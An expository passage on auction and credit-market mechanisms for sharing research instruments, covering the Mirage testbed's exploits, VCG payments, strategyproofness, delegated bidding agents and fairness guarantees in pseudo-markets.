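Under *profit sharing*, the winners' payments went back to all the projects in proportion to their shares, which matched their starting balances. If 16 projects each had 1,000 shares and two had 2,000, a winning bid of 1,590 credits would return about 80 to each project with 1,000 shares, including those that hadn't bid. Projects that didn't bid in a busy week therefore built up credits from the winners' payments, so a project that started with 1,000 could later offer 1,590.

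The *savings tax* stopped idle projects from accumulating credit indefinitely. Every four hours, Mirage took 5 percent of whatever a project had above its starting balance and shared the proceeds among everyone. A project with 1,600 credits, 600 above its starting balance, would pay 30 the first time. It would lose half of its excess in a little over two days, ignoring its share of the proceeds. The designers chose the rate so that a project with an empty account could recover half its balance in a few days and all of it in a week.

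This seems rather fast for researchers whose deadlines are months apart. A project that held back before one conference's February deadline would have lost almost all of its reward by the next conference's April deadline. The designers could not say whether another rate would have worked better because, as Ng (2011) admits in *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems*, the team didn't properly collect the data needed to compare tax rates.

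One project used 36 percent of all the node hours and the top four used three quarters, while seven of the 18 registered projects used none. Prices per node hour ranged from about 0.0003 credits to 3.4, a ratio of roughly 10,000 to one, and rose steeply before deadlines. The designers took this as evidence that users value the same hour very differently, which first-come booking ignores. They are probably right, but the ratio exaggerates the difference, because some users bid almost nothing when they saw no competition, however much they valued the time.

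It is also unclear how much better off the auction made its users. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) points out that one can't find out by replaying Mirage's bids under a simpler rule, because people would have made different requests under that rule. The wait for the auction was a clearer drawback. About 10 percent of bids came from users who couldn't wait even an hour for it to run, and users asked for a fixed "buy-it-now" price that would let them skip it.

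Mirage's users bid because there was no other way to get a mote. The same group ran a second market, Bellagio, on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. Everyone on PlanetLab already received a free share, and the auction sold only a larger one. Bellagio attracted 23 bids from 13 organisations before it closed in the summer of 2005. AuYoung and colleagues conclude that the extra processing power wasn't worth the trouble of bidding.

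### Four ways to pay less

Mirage's designers knew from the start that it wasn't strategyproof, but they wanted a working system quickly and were curious to see what users would do. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes four strategies that users adopted.

The simplest strategy was underbidding. Everyone could see the outstanding bids, so users had no reason to offer much when demand was low. One user regularly bid 1 or 2 credits when nobody else was bidding. This did no harm by itself, since nobody else wanted the motes.

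Problems arose when another user arrived before the auction closed. In theory, the two would raise their bids in turn until the one with less need gave up. A few users adjusted their bids like this, and some stayed until the last minute to beat a rival narrowly. But most bid once and logged out, and others changed their bid only once. The motes could then go to whoever was still logged in, even if someone who had logged out would have bid more.

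Another strategy exploited the way Mirage sold time in advance. Before the April deadline, all 72 hours on offer were usually taken, and each passing hour added one new hour at the end of that window. A request for 16 hours would fit once 16 new hours had accumulated, while a request for 32 needed 16 more. The shorter request won regardless of price, and it used up the new hours, so the user who wanted 32 had to start waiting again. Others could then get in ahead of the 16-hour request by asking for eight hours, and so on. Eventually nobody could get more than two hours at a time, which is too short for an experiment that needs a day.

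The designers replaced the auction on March 29, 2005. They hid outstanding bids, which left users little opportunity to underbid and rebid. They also extended the period on sale to 104 hours but required every session to start within the first 72. The longest permitted session was 32 hours, so any session that met this requirement could run to its full length. Long and short requests became eligible at the same moment and competed on price again.

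Four days later, the user who had exploited the 72-hour window was using another exploit, which the designers called the *auction sandwich attack*. The greedy procedure had always been vulnerable to it, but nobody had noticed. Mirage still published past winning bids so that users could see what time cost, and these showed that almost everyone was requesting all 97 motes of the larger type. The user also wanted all 97, but split the request into three.

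| Bidder | Motes | Hours | Credits bid | Credits per node hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.512 |
| Sandwich user | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.813 |
| Sandwich user | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.052 |
| Sandwich user | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.008 |

The bid for 40 motes offered the most per node hour, so the software granted it first. That left 57 motes, and no request for 97 could fit into 57. The software went on down the list until it reached the two small bids, which together asked for exactly 57. (Ng and colleagues print the rival's price as 0.0512, but 1,590 credits for 3,104 node hours is 0.512.)

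The sandwich user got all 97 motes for four hours for 136 credits, or 0.35 per node hour. A single bid for the same motes would have needed at least 199 credits to beat the rival's 0.512 per node hour. The trick saved about a third of the price, and the rival had to wait despite offering more per node hour overall.

Ng and colleagues suggested several repairs. Mirage could use more computing time to look for a better combination of bids. It could allow each user only one bid at a time, or forbid a user to hold two sessions that overlap. It could consider a user's overlapping bids from the cheapest up, so that the expensive one could no longer help the others win. A fee for each change to a bid would discourage people from starting low and raising their bids gradually. But the limits on bids would inconvenience an honest user with two small experiments to run at once, and a dishonest user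 might evade them by asking a colleague to place the other bids.

The designers came to distrust fixes of this kind. Chun and colleagues wanted an auction that users couldn't manipulate, or at least couldn't practically work out how to manipulate. The standard strategyproof auction for combinations of goods takes too much computation, and simplifying its calculations generally means it is no longer strategyproof. Ng later designed Roller, an auction in which users gain nothing by misstating how much they want or what it is worth to them, although they may still gain by misstating when they need it.

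### What an agent would do for nothing

Nobody has reported running Mirage with AI agents, so one can only infer what they would do from what held back its human users, which was often the effort involved. Mirage had a command-line tool that could have automated bidding in 2005, but someone still had to decide what to automate, and most users had experiments to run.

Rebidding would change the most if agents did the bidding. The people who bid once and logged out gave up an advantage because it wasn't worth an evening at the keyboard. An agent can revise its bid every few seconds until the auction closes. If only one laboratory has such an agent, it wins time from people who need it more. If every laboratory has one, an open auction might work better than it did with people, because a user who cares more would no longer lose by going home. Ng and colleagues doubted that automatic bidders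 could manage this when users want combinations of motes, since each bidder would have to predict the result by running something like Mirage's own calculation. For a greedy procedure and a few dozen bids, that calculation now takes very little computing.

Agents would probably also have shortened sessions faster than people did, who pushed them down to two hours over one deadline season. Software that tries every permitted length each hour would immediately detect that shorter requests were winning, and a group of such agents might reach the one-hour minimum within days. No laboratory could then run a long experiment, even though each agent was doing its best for its own laboratory.

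The sandwich needed more insight, and the designers report only one person who found it. Once someone has the idea, finding a profitable split takes only arithmetic on published data, so an agent could look for one before every auction. The trick might then stop working, because it depends on everyone else wanting all 97 motes. If several agents split their requests, their small bids will compete for the leftover motes and drive up the price. Ng and colleagues also foresaw a subtler strategy, in which a user who could win now waits for a later auction with weaker competition. A person would have to keep checking for the right hour, which an agent can do with almost no effort.

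The same patience could be useful in an exchange like Cassini's, where finding a swap among four teams took a broker and special software. Agents could search for such swaps continuously as their teams' needs changed.

The proposed fee for changing a bid in Mirage should work about as well on agents as on people, because an agent would pay it in credits that its laboratory could have spent on motes. Hiding bids also helps, but when Mirage did this in March, it left past results visible, and one researcher with an April deadline used them to exploit the auction.

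## When is telling the truth a bidder's best policy?

Mirage's winners paid what they had bid, so users had a reason to bid less than the motes were worth to them. How much less depended on what they expected others to do. Under a strategyproof rule, a bidder does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others do, which makes truth a *dominant strategy*. Under a weaker standard, truth is the best report only on average, and only if the others are truthful too.

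The stronger standard suits AI agents because an agent bidding under such a rule needs to know only what its own principal wants. It gains nothing by modelling its rivals, and its principal can check its bids without knowing what anyone else did. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, add that effort spent learning competitors' valuations is pure waste for society, since finding the best allocation doesn't require it.

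### Paying the second-highest bid

The simplest strategyproof auction sells one item. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed it in 1961.

Suppose Thursday's microscope session is worth 60 to the virus laboratory, and the winner pays the highest rival bid. If that rival bid is 45, the laboratory gains 15 by bidding 60, or any other amount above 45. A bid of 40 would lose the session. If the highest rival bid is 70, a bid of 60 loses, but the laboratory could win only by paying 70 for something worth 60. No bid does better than 60 because the laboratory's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. If winners paid their own bids, as in Mirage, a bid of 60 would gain nothing. Against a rival bid of 45, the best bid would be just over 45, but the laboratory can't know that in advance.

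### Two nights on a telescope

Facilities usually have more than one session to allocate, and laboratories care about combinations. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s, and economists call the result the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule*, or VCG. Each bidder reports a value for every combination it might receive. The operator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and charges each bidder for what its presence costs the others. Bidder i pays

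pᵢ = maxₓ Σ vⱼ(x) − Σ vⱼ(x*)

where both sums run over every bidder j except i, vⱼ(x) is the value that j reports for allocation x, and x* is the allocation the operator chose. The payment is the most that the others could have had in i's absence, minus what they get now.

Suppose two telescope nights are for sale. Laboratory A needs both for one long observation, so it values the pair at 100 and a single night at nothing. Laboratory B values one night at 70, laboratory C values one at 60, and neither has any use for a second. B and C's values total 130, which is more than A's 100, so they each win a night.

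| Laboratory | Value of its night | Best total without it | What the others get now | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 70 | 100 (both nights to A) | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 100 (both nights to A) | 70 | 30 | 30 |

Nobody can do better by misreporting. B wins a night and pays 40 with any report above 40, so a lower report can only lose it the night. C likewise wins a night and pays 30 with any report above 30. If B claimed the pair was worth 140, it would win both nights and pay 100, although it can use only one. A could win the pair by claiming a value above 130, but it would pay 130 for something worth 100 to it. A could also claim that a single night was worth 65, which would beat C, but it would pay 60 for a night it can't use.

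The same reasoning works with any number of bidders and items. A bidder's gain is its true value for the chosen allocation minus its payment. Under the payment formula, this gain equals the allocation's total value to everyone, counting this bidder's true value and the others' reported values, minus an amount the bidder cannot affect. The operator picks the allocation with the highest reported total, so a bidder that reports truthfully gets the operator to maximise the bidder's own gain.

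The operator collects 70, although A offered 100, and it could collect much less. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two radio licences in which one company offers $2 billion for the pair and two others offer $2 billion each for a single licence. The two others win and pay nothing. The telescope's operator would also collect nothing if B and C each valued a night at 100, so its income can fall when bids rise.

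A's all-or-nothing demand causes this. If A valued each night separately at 50, B and C would still win, but they would pay 50 each and the operator would collect 100. Ausubel and Milgrom show that VCG's main weaknesses, including joint manipulation by losing bidders, disappear when every bidder treats the items as substitutes. One bidder that needs a package is enough to bring them back. Laboratories often need packages, such as the plant laboratory's two whole days, so VCG is an awkward fit for shared facilities.

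The operator can't simply charge more. Theorems from 1979 show that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only rule that makes truth a dominant strategy, always finds the best allocation, and charges losing bidders nothing. A facility that doesn't want the money can't simply return it to the bidders either, because a bidder could then gain by misreporting. Suppose the operator split the 70 equally among the three laboratories. If B then reported 41, it would still win and still pay 40, but C's payment would rise to 59 and B's rebate from about 23 to 33.

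Ausubel and Milgrom think the low income explains why hardly anyone uses VCG for large sales, since other package auctions have worked, including ones for Chilean school meals and London bus routes. A telescope's operators need income less than a government selling spectrum does, but a company renting out processors would probably object as much as any seller. The proof assumes that bidders have other uses for their money, so it doesn't directly apply to credits.

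### Without payments

Truthfulness is much harder to secure when nobody pays. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about groups that must choose one outcome for everyone. If at least three outcomes are possible, and participants may rank them in any order, then the only strategyproof rule is to let one participant decide. (The theorem covers rules that don't involve chance.)

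Suppose a telescope's users vote on whether to install a red, a blue or an infrared camera. An astronomer who prefers infrared, then blue, does better to vote for blue if infrared has little support and blue is close behind red. A more elaborate voting system may hide this temptation, but some users will still face it in some election. The Borda count has the same weakness when applicants rank each other's proposals.

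The theorem doesn't apply in full when an operator divides sessions among laboratories that each care only about their own share, because this rules out some rankings of the possible outcomes. The operator could draw lots to decide the order in which laboratories choose, and let each take its whole share in one turn. This is strategyproof, since a laboratory can do no better than take the sessions it likes best from those left. But a laboratory that only slightly prefers Thursday may choose first and take the Thursday session that another laboratory needs because its sample will decay on Friday.

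Letting the laboratories take turns choosing one session each seems fairer, but it gives them a reason to choose strategically again. If the virus laboratory likes Thursday best but only Monday is popular, it should take Monday first, because Thursday will still be available on its next turn. Payments help because they distinguish strong needs from weak ones, which a lottery cannot do.

### When nobody can find the best allocation

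VCG requires the operator to find the best allocation, not just a good one. With three laboratories and twelve sessions, there are 3¹², or 531,441, ways to hand out every session, which a computer can check in a moment. With ten laboratories and a hundred sessions, there are 10¹⁰⁰. Computer scientists classify this problem as NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every large case of such a problem quickly. Good software can often solve real cases anyway, but to set the payments, the operator must also solve the problem again with each winner removed in turn.

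*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, by Nisan and Ronen (2011), shows that combining VCG payments with a fast method that finds a good, but not necessarily optimal, allocation generally destroys bidders' incentive to be truthful.

A small change to the telescope example shows how. Let A value the pair of nights at 130 and C value one night at 50, while B still values one at 70. The best allocation gives both nights to A. Suppose the operator instead accepts bids from highest to lowest value per night, as Mirage did. The operator accepts B's bid of 70 first. A offers 65 a night but needs both, so its bid no longer fits, and C gets the other night. The total value is 120 rather than 130. Without B, this method would have given A both nights, so the other bidders would have received a total value of 130 instead of C's 50. The formula charges B the difference of 80 for a night B values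 at 70.

B would have done better to report 60, which would have left the nights to A. A could also have claimed that the pair was worth 145, in which case it would have won, paid 120 and gained 10. Either lie leads to the better allocation, and Nisan and Ronen found this to be typical. Under VCG payments, a bidder's only reason to lie is to help a flawed method reach a better result, measured by the bidder's true value and the others' reports.

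They also proved that almost every sensible shortcut has this flaw. If a rule with VCG payments is truthful but doesn't always find the best allocation, it must sometimes deny an item to the only bidder who wants it. An operator can keep truth-telling the best policy by offering fewer options and searching all of them, such as by selling the two nights only as a pair. In the original example, A would then win with 100, even though B and C could have had 130.

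Nisan and Ronen suggest letting each bidder submit an *appeal* along with its true valuations. An appeal is a suggested change to the reports that the operator feeds into its method. The operator tries the original reports and every suggestion, then keeps the allocation worth most according to the original reports. A bidder that has found a useful lie can submit it as a suggestion and still report its values honestly. This falls short of strict strategyproofness, but it could suit AI agents, which can search for useful suggestions far more persistently than people can.

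### Workloads made of linked stages

How hard it is to find the best allocation depends on how the resources are connected. AI services often run in stages on machines with different owners. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) asked when prices and truthful bids can allocate the capacity of such linked stages. They describe a city's traffic monitor that uses cameras, small roadside computers and a large model in a data centre. An alert from this system is worthless if it arrives after the vehicle has passed.

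Each stage supports a group of services. If any two groups are either nested or completely separate, the operator can find the best allocation by accepting tasks in order of value as long as they fit. For example, if a video-processing stage supports the traffic monitor and a parking service, and a language model supports both of these and a chatbot, the video stage's group is nested inside the language model's. The condition holds when the dependencies branch like a tree, and also when they are *series-parallel*, meaning that one can build the whole network by joining pieces end to end or side by side.

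The simple method can fail when two groups overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose the parking service needs both the video stage and a map database, the traffic monitor needs only the video stage, and a delivery service needs only the database. The video stage and the database can each handle one task. If the parking task is worth 10 and the other two are worth 7 each, the operator accepts the parking task first and has no room for the others, which would have been worth 14 together.

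Lovén and colleagues show that with nested or separate groups, there are prices at which demand matches capacity, and truthful bidding is a dominant strategy within each allocation period if the operator charges VCG payments. In more complex networks both guarantees can fail, though not always together. Prices that match demand to capacity still exist in many of these cases. Truthful bidding stops being dominant when the operator's method misses the best allocation, for the reason Nisan and Ronen gave, but it would remain dominant if the operator had time to find the exact best allocation.

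The simulations support this explanation. In a network with one such overlap, the simple method missed the best allocation in 14.7 percent of rounds under heavy load. The loss was small, with even the worst of 2,000 rounds reaching 95 percent of the best possible value, but it was enough to let bidders gain by lying. Bidders searched for false reports that would benefit them at 20 combinations of capacity and number of bidders. They found such reports at all 13 combinations where the method sometimes missed the best allocation, and at none of the seven where it always found it. In the networks without such overlaps, the largest gain from lying was zero, apart from rounding errors.

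When a market set prices by repeated adjustment, truthful bidding was not always the best policy, even on the tree-like network. Bidders could gain by misreporting their values at 12 of the 20 combinations, most often by overstating them by 10 to 30 percent. The market stopped adjusting prices after 15 steps and then gave priority to bidders whose reported values exceeded the price by the most, so exaggerating raised a bidder's priority. Bidders could gain by lying in 4 percent of runs at full capacity and in 94 percent when capacity fell to a tenth. Settled prices are therefore no evidence of honest bids, especially when the resource is scarce.

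The guarantees also depend on strong assumptions. Each task needs at most one ready-made bundle of stages, whose speed and quality stay fixed during the period. A principal's tasks have separate values that add up, and they don't share a budget. Nobody bids as part of a group, and the operator follows its own rules. A laboratory with 100 credits a month for all its work breaks the budget assumption. A guarantee for a single period also doesn't stop an agent from delaying a bid until a quieter hour.

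Overlaps are easy to create by accident. Lovén and colleagues produced one by recording two AI agents at work and combining the recordings so that both used the same tool. A joint usage limit on two services in the tree-like network also created an overlap. They suggest having an intermediary manage the overlapping part and sell it as a single product, promising only what it is certain to deliver. In the simulated network with one overlap, this restored the best allocation of the capacity on offer, but the system accepted about a fifth less work.

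### Being honest with one's own agent

An agent could make honesty the best policy for its principal even when the operator's rule isn't strategyproof. The idea comes from the *revelation principle*, a standard result in economics. An equilibrium under an allocation rule is a set of strategies from which no bidder gains by departing alone. Given any allocation rule and an equilibrium under it, the operator can switch to a new rule under which bidders report their valuations and the operator plays their equilibrium strategies for them. A bidder can't gain by lying under the new rule, because lying has the same effect as departing from the equilibrium under the old one.

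An AI agent, instead of the auction's operator, can turn a bidder's true value into its best bid. Suppose a laboratory values a session at 200 in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and its one rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 300. The laboratory's best bid is 100, which wins a third of the time and gains 33 on average. If its agent always bids half the value the laboratory reports, the laboratory gets this bid by truthfully reporting 200. If it reported 150, the agent would bid 75 and the average gain would fall to 31.

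The laboratory has to trust the agent for this to work. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, calculates the most a principal can gain by lying to an agent that uses a fixed rule to turn reports into bids. This maximum gain, which Dube calls *within-range regret*, is the principal's payoff from the best bid that any report could make the agent place, minus the payoff from the bid it places after an honest report. Honesty is the principal's best policy exactly when this regret is zero.

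The agent that halves its principal's value passes this test. An agent that bids the full reported value fails it in the same auction, because a principal who honestly reported 200 would pay 200 if it won and gain nothing, so it should report 100 instead. If the winner paid the second-highest bid, the two results would be reversed.

An agent can also pass the test and still be useless. For example, an agent that always bids 10 gives its principal no reason to lie, because it ignores the principal's reports. Dube randomly generated 60,000 games and found that in 58 percent of them an agent's within-range regret was smaller than its shortfall from the best possible bid. A principal with little to gain by lying to its agent may therefore still gain a lot by replacing it.

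To be honest, a principal also needs a way to tell its agent what it wants. Advertisers who use automated bidders can often enter only a budget and a maximum bid. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023) points out that these settings may be too simple to express an advertiser's real preferences, in which case no report is fully honest. Even when the settings are adequate, an advertiser can sometimes gain by misstating its budget to its own bidder in second-price auctions, as *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) shows. An agent built on a language model can accept a fuller description of the principal's preferences but may misinterpret it.

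### When the other agents react

Dube's calculation holds the rivals' behaviour fixed, but agents that meet repeatedly may learn from one another. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied pairs of agents that learned from experience which bids earned the most. In repeated second-price auctions, one principal valued each item at 1 and the other at 0.5. The agent with the higher value soon won every time but paid only about 0.27 on average, not 0.5. The losing agent earned nothing whichever losing bid it placed, so it never learned to bid its full value.

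This gives a principal a reason to lie to its own agent. If the principal values the item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.5, its agent always loses when the principal reports 0.4, but always wins and pays about 0.27 when the principal reports 1. With the same kind of agent, honesty is the best policy in auctions where winners pay their own bids. The reverse is true for an agent that simply bids the value it is told, so an operator can't tell from the auction format alone whether principals will be honest with their agents. The result also depends on how the agents learn. Earlier researchers found that agents do learn to bid truthfully if they begin with a long period of random bidding. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the loss of income to be smaller when there are many bidders.

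The problem also arises outside auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit, and if both report it honestly to their agents, each earns 1/36. If one firm instead reports 3/8, it earns 1/32, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. When both firms choose the best lie in response to each other, both report 2/5 and each earns 1/50, which is less than if both had been honest, even though each agent faithfully serves its firm based on the cost it was given.

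There may also be several equilibria. Even a second-price auction has some that are not truthful. In one, the bidder with the higher value bids that value while the other bids almost nothing, and neither gains by changing its bid alone. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that an operator is guaranteed to lose nothing by replacing a complicated rule with a simple request for valuations only if it assumes that bidders will play the equilibrium it prefers.

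In one of his examples, two participants each report a 0 or a 1. Neither loses anything if both tell the truth or both lie, but each loses 1 if only one lies. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. The operator can remove the lying equilibrium by adding an option that is better for participants than any lie but worse than the truth once nobody lies. This more complicated rule works better than simply asking for a 0 or a 1. The example matters for agents that play an equilibrium on their principals' behalf, because they have to settle on the same one.

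Whitmeyer shows that if money can change hands freely, the operator can make truthful reporting the only equilibrium at almost no expected cost. The operator adds side bets between participants, with payoffs that depend on their reports and average zero when everyone is honest. Large enough bets remove every other equilibrium. The operator has to know how likely each valuation is, and the participants have to be able to pay when they lose, which would be difficult for a laboratory that has only 100 credits for the month.

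## What can credits guarantee when no money changes hands?

Selling microscope sessions for dollars would be a simple way to learn who needs them most, but it would favour laboratories with large grants over those with urgent samples. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) starts from the premise that a scientific instrument shared by several university laboratories is public, so money ideally shouldn't decide who gets it. Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to 210 regional food banks in the United States, had a similar worry before it opened a market in 2005. According to Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, its staff knew that food banks would reveal their wishes more credibly if they had to pay, but feared that each food bank's budget would then depend on how well it raised funds. The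 charity instead created its own currency and gave more of it to food banks that served more poor people.

A laboratory can use its credits only for time on the same instrument, so it has a reason to save them for the nights that matter most to it. Credits left after the last night of the season are useless, so a laboratory with any use for that night should be willing to bid all it has.

Earlier in the season, a high bid means that a laboratory values that night more than its other nights, but not that it needs the night more than a rival does. Without money, the operator has no common scale for comparing their needs. Ratings from 1 to 10 wouldn't provide one because, as Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, laboratories may mean different things by a 7, or may answer 10 every time.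 Researchers who study pseudo-markets have therefore turned from total value to how much each user can secure for itself whatever the others do.

### Fair share and ideal utility

Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, consider a group of users who share one instrument for T rounds, such as a telescope for T nights. Each user has a *fair share* α, the fraction of nights that the operator intends it to have, and the shares add up to 1. Every night, each user draws a random need, which specifies a number of consecutive nights and a value per night. A user that needs five nights gets no value from four. If the user can't start that night, the need lapses and the user draws a new one the next night.

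A user's *ideal utility* is the highest average value per night it could get if it had no competitors but could hold the instrument for no more than its fair share of the time. A laboratory with a quarter share, whose needs each last one night, would take the quarter of nights it values most. The benchmark depends only on that laboratory's own needs, so nobody has to compare its science with anyone else's.

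Rotation can do very badly by this measure, even though it looks fair. Suppose 20 laboratories take turns using a telescope, and each needs it on a random one night in 20. Each gets an equal share of nights but needs the telescope on only one in 20 of them, so it gets 5 percent of its ideal utility. On 64 percent of nights, at least one laboratory needs the telescope. Rotation suits users who value every night about equally, but not those who need the telescope for rare events such as supernovae.

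In the auction that Banerjee and colleagues propose, each user starts with αT credits, so there is one credit in circulation for each night. Whenever the instrument is free, users state how many nights they want, starting immediately, and how much they bid per night. The highest bid per night wins the whole booking, and the winner pays that amount for every night of it. Bookings of more than one night must meet a reserve price, r. Without it, a user could book a month for almost nothing on a quiet evening and shut out every urgent request that came up later. (Mirage had the opposite trouble, with short bookings crowding out long ones.)

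### Where the one half comes from

Suppose a laboratory works out which needs it would serve if it had no competitors, bids exactly r per night for those while its credits last, and ignores the rest. It can fall short of its ideal utility in two ways.

It may run out of credits. At r credits a night, αT credits buy αT/r nights, which is a fraction 1/r of its fair share. Or rivals may outbid it. They hold at most T credits between them and must pay at least r for every night on which they block the laboratory, so they can block no more than T/r nights. That leaves it at least T(1 − 1/r) nights to compete for. The rivals can't predict when it will need the instrument, so the remaining nights are on average as useful to it as any others, and it gets 1 − 1/r of its ideal utility from them. The laboratory can therefore count on the smaller of the two fractions:

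min(1/r, 1 − 1/r)

Raising the reserve price makes 1/r smaller and 1 − 1/r larger. The two are equal at r = 2, where the laboratory gets at least half of its ideal utility, even if its rivals pool their credits and bid only to harm it.

For example, a laboratory with a quarter share of a telescope's 100-night season has 25 credits, and its rivals have 75 in total. Ideally, the laboratory would use the telescope on 25 nights.

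| Reserve price | Nights its credits can buy | Nights its rivals can block | Nights it needs among the rest | Nights it can count on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 1.75 | 14.3 | 42.9 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 20.3 | 6.25 |

A reserve of 2 secures 12.5 nights, or half the ideal. A reserve of 1.75 does slightly better here because the rivals hold only 75 credits, while the simple formula counts all 100. Using 75 replaces 1 − 1/r with 1 − (1 − α)/r. When shares are small, the two formulas give nearly the same result, and 2 is the best choice.

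These figures are long-run averages. For a limited number of nights, the theorem subtracts an allowance for bad luck, which grows with the longest possible booking and shrinks only with the square root of the number of nights. For a quarter share and bookings of up to five nights, the allowance is 2c at 100 nights and 0.2c at 10,000, where c is a constant that Banerjee and colleagues don't specify. Unless c is small, the theorem guarantees nothing over a single 100-night season.

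A reserve of 2 also wastes telescope time. If everyone wants several nights in a row, 100 credits buy only 50 nights, and the remaining nights go unused. But with a much lower reserve, rivals could tie up the telescope for most of the season.

### Why no rule can promise everyone more

No other rule can guarantee every user more than half in this setting. To see why, suppose 100 users have equal shares and each occasionally needs the instrument for ten nights in a row. These needs arise just often enough that a user without competitors would occupy the instrument 1 percent of the time, so the users' ideals would together fill every night.

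But the needs begin at random. When the instrument is free, about nine nights pass before anybody needs it. It is then busy for ten nights, and any need that arises in the meantime lapses. The instrument is therefore in use only about 52 percent of the time, and this falls towards half with more users and longer bookings. Even an operator who knew every user's true need the moment it arose could do no better. Because needs overlap and can't wait, the users in this example can together get only about half of the ideal, and charging real money wouldn't change that.

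Needs that last one night conflict less than longer ones. If four laboratories each need the telescope on a random one night in four, at least one of them needs it on 68 percent of nights. If n laboratories each need it on one night in n, the figure falls toward 63 percent, or 1 − 1/e, as n grows. The half that bidders could guarantee themselves was below this ceiling, so there was room for improvement for one-night needs.

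### Better bids for one-night needs

A user that always bids the same amount can't guarantee itself more than half. If it bids 2 or more, its credits buy at most half of the nights it wants. If it bids less than 2, its rivals can slightly outbid it for over half of the season. *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) improves on this by having the user bid a random amount between 0 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41) on each of its best nights.

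Suppose the rivals bid b every night, where b is between 1 and 2.41. Their credits run out after a fraction 1/b of the season. Until then, the user wins a night it wants with probability 1 − b/2.41, and afterwards it always wins. The fraction it wins overall is

(1/b)(1 − b/2.41) + (1 − 1/b) = 1 − 1/2.41 ≈ 0.59

The b cancels out, so the rivals gain nothing by choosing one bid over another. A wider range of bids would win more often but could exhaust the user's credits. Lin and colleagues also simulated 100,000 rounds in which everyone bid like this, and each user got close to the ceiling of about 63 percent, compared with half when everyone always bid 2.

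*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) describes a later rule in which users don't choose a bid. They either ask for the night or stay silent. The operator picks a winner at random from those who asked and charges it more when more users asked: 1.33 credits for one, 1.78 for two and 2 for three. A user that asks on the fraction α of nights it values most is guaranteed 62.5 percent of its ideal utility in the long run. Rivals can't choose their bids either, so they have fewer ways to hurt it.

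A strategy that protects a user whatever the others do may not be the best reply when the others use it too. If all users follow the recommended strategy under this rule, they end the season with unspent credits, and one of them could gain by requesting the resource more often. When shares are equal, raising every charge by about 2 percent removes this incentive but lowers the guarantee to 61 percent.

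Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, returned to the plain credit auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid in credits. A user that adjusts its bids to the number of rounds left and its current share of the remaining credits can secure what he calls its *fair floor*. For a laboratory with one of four equal shares, the floor is a quarter of the total value that four copies of the laboratory would get if each night went to the copy that valued it most. For the laboratory that needs one night in four, the floor is 68 percent of its ideal utility, or 17 of its 25 nights, and no rule could guarantee more.

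His proof also makes an allowance for losses. Applied to this laboratory, his formulas give an allowance larger than the guarantee itself until more than 600,000 rounds have passed, which would take over a year with an auction every minute and more than 1,600 years with one every night. The real losses may be far smaller.

### When one night serves several users

When one telescope image can help several research groups, each has a reason to *free-ride* by understating its interest in the hope that the others will pay for the observation. Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, let the operator exclude groups that don't pay, for instance by giving them the data later. Each night, the groups report how many credits the observation is worth to them, and it goes ahead only if their payments cover its cost.

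Ideal utility is no longer a sensible benchmark because one group's night can also benefit the others. Onyeze and colleagues instead ask whether any set of users could pool their shares and choose observations that every member of the set would prefer to the outcome. If no set can, the outcome is in the *core*. They describe an equilibrium that comes close to the core, though the possible gap grows slowly with the number of users.

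The guarantee holds however the groups' needs are related on a given night, so it covers astronomers who all want to see the same supernova. But it is weaker than the earlier guarantees because it depends on what the other groups do. In this equilibrium, every group scales its reports so that its credits last the season. If the others overspend and run out early, a careful group may be left with nobody to share costs with, and would have done better to overspend too.

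### How well do real facilities fit?

The one-half guarantee holds however rivals behave, provided they can't tell when the laboratory will need the instrument. If they knew its 25 nights in advance, they could outbid a standing offer of 2 on all of them for little more than 50 of their 75 credits. A conference deadline that sends everyone to the same cluster in the same week has a similar effect, without any malice. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Britain allocates research computing, examined a year of job records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in Indiana. Demand came in bursts, mostly during working hours, and a few accounts submitted a disproportionate share of the jobs.

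A laboratory's own needs are also related over time, since a failed experiment today usually means another attempt tomorrow. Csóka notes that his analysis would then no longer be exact. Bookings in the model also start at once, whereas observatories often fix their telescope schedules months ahead. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if rivals could reserve every second night in advance, a user that needs two nights in a row might get nothing.

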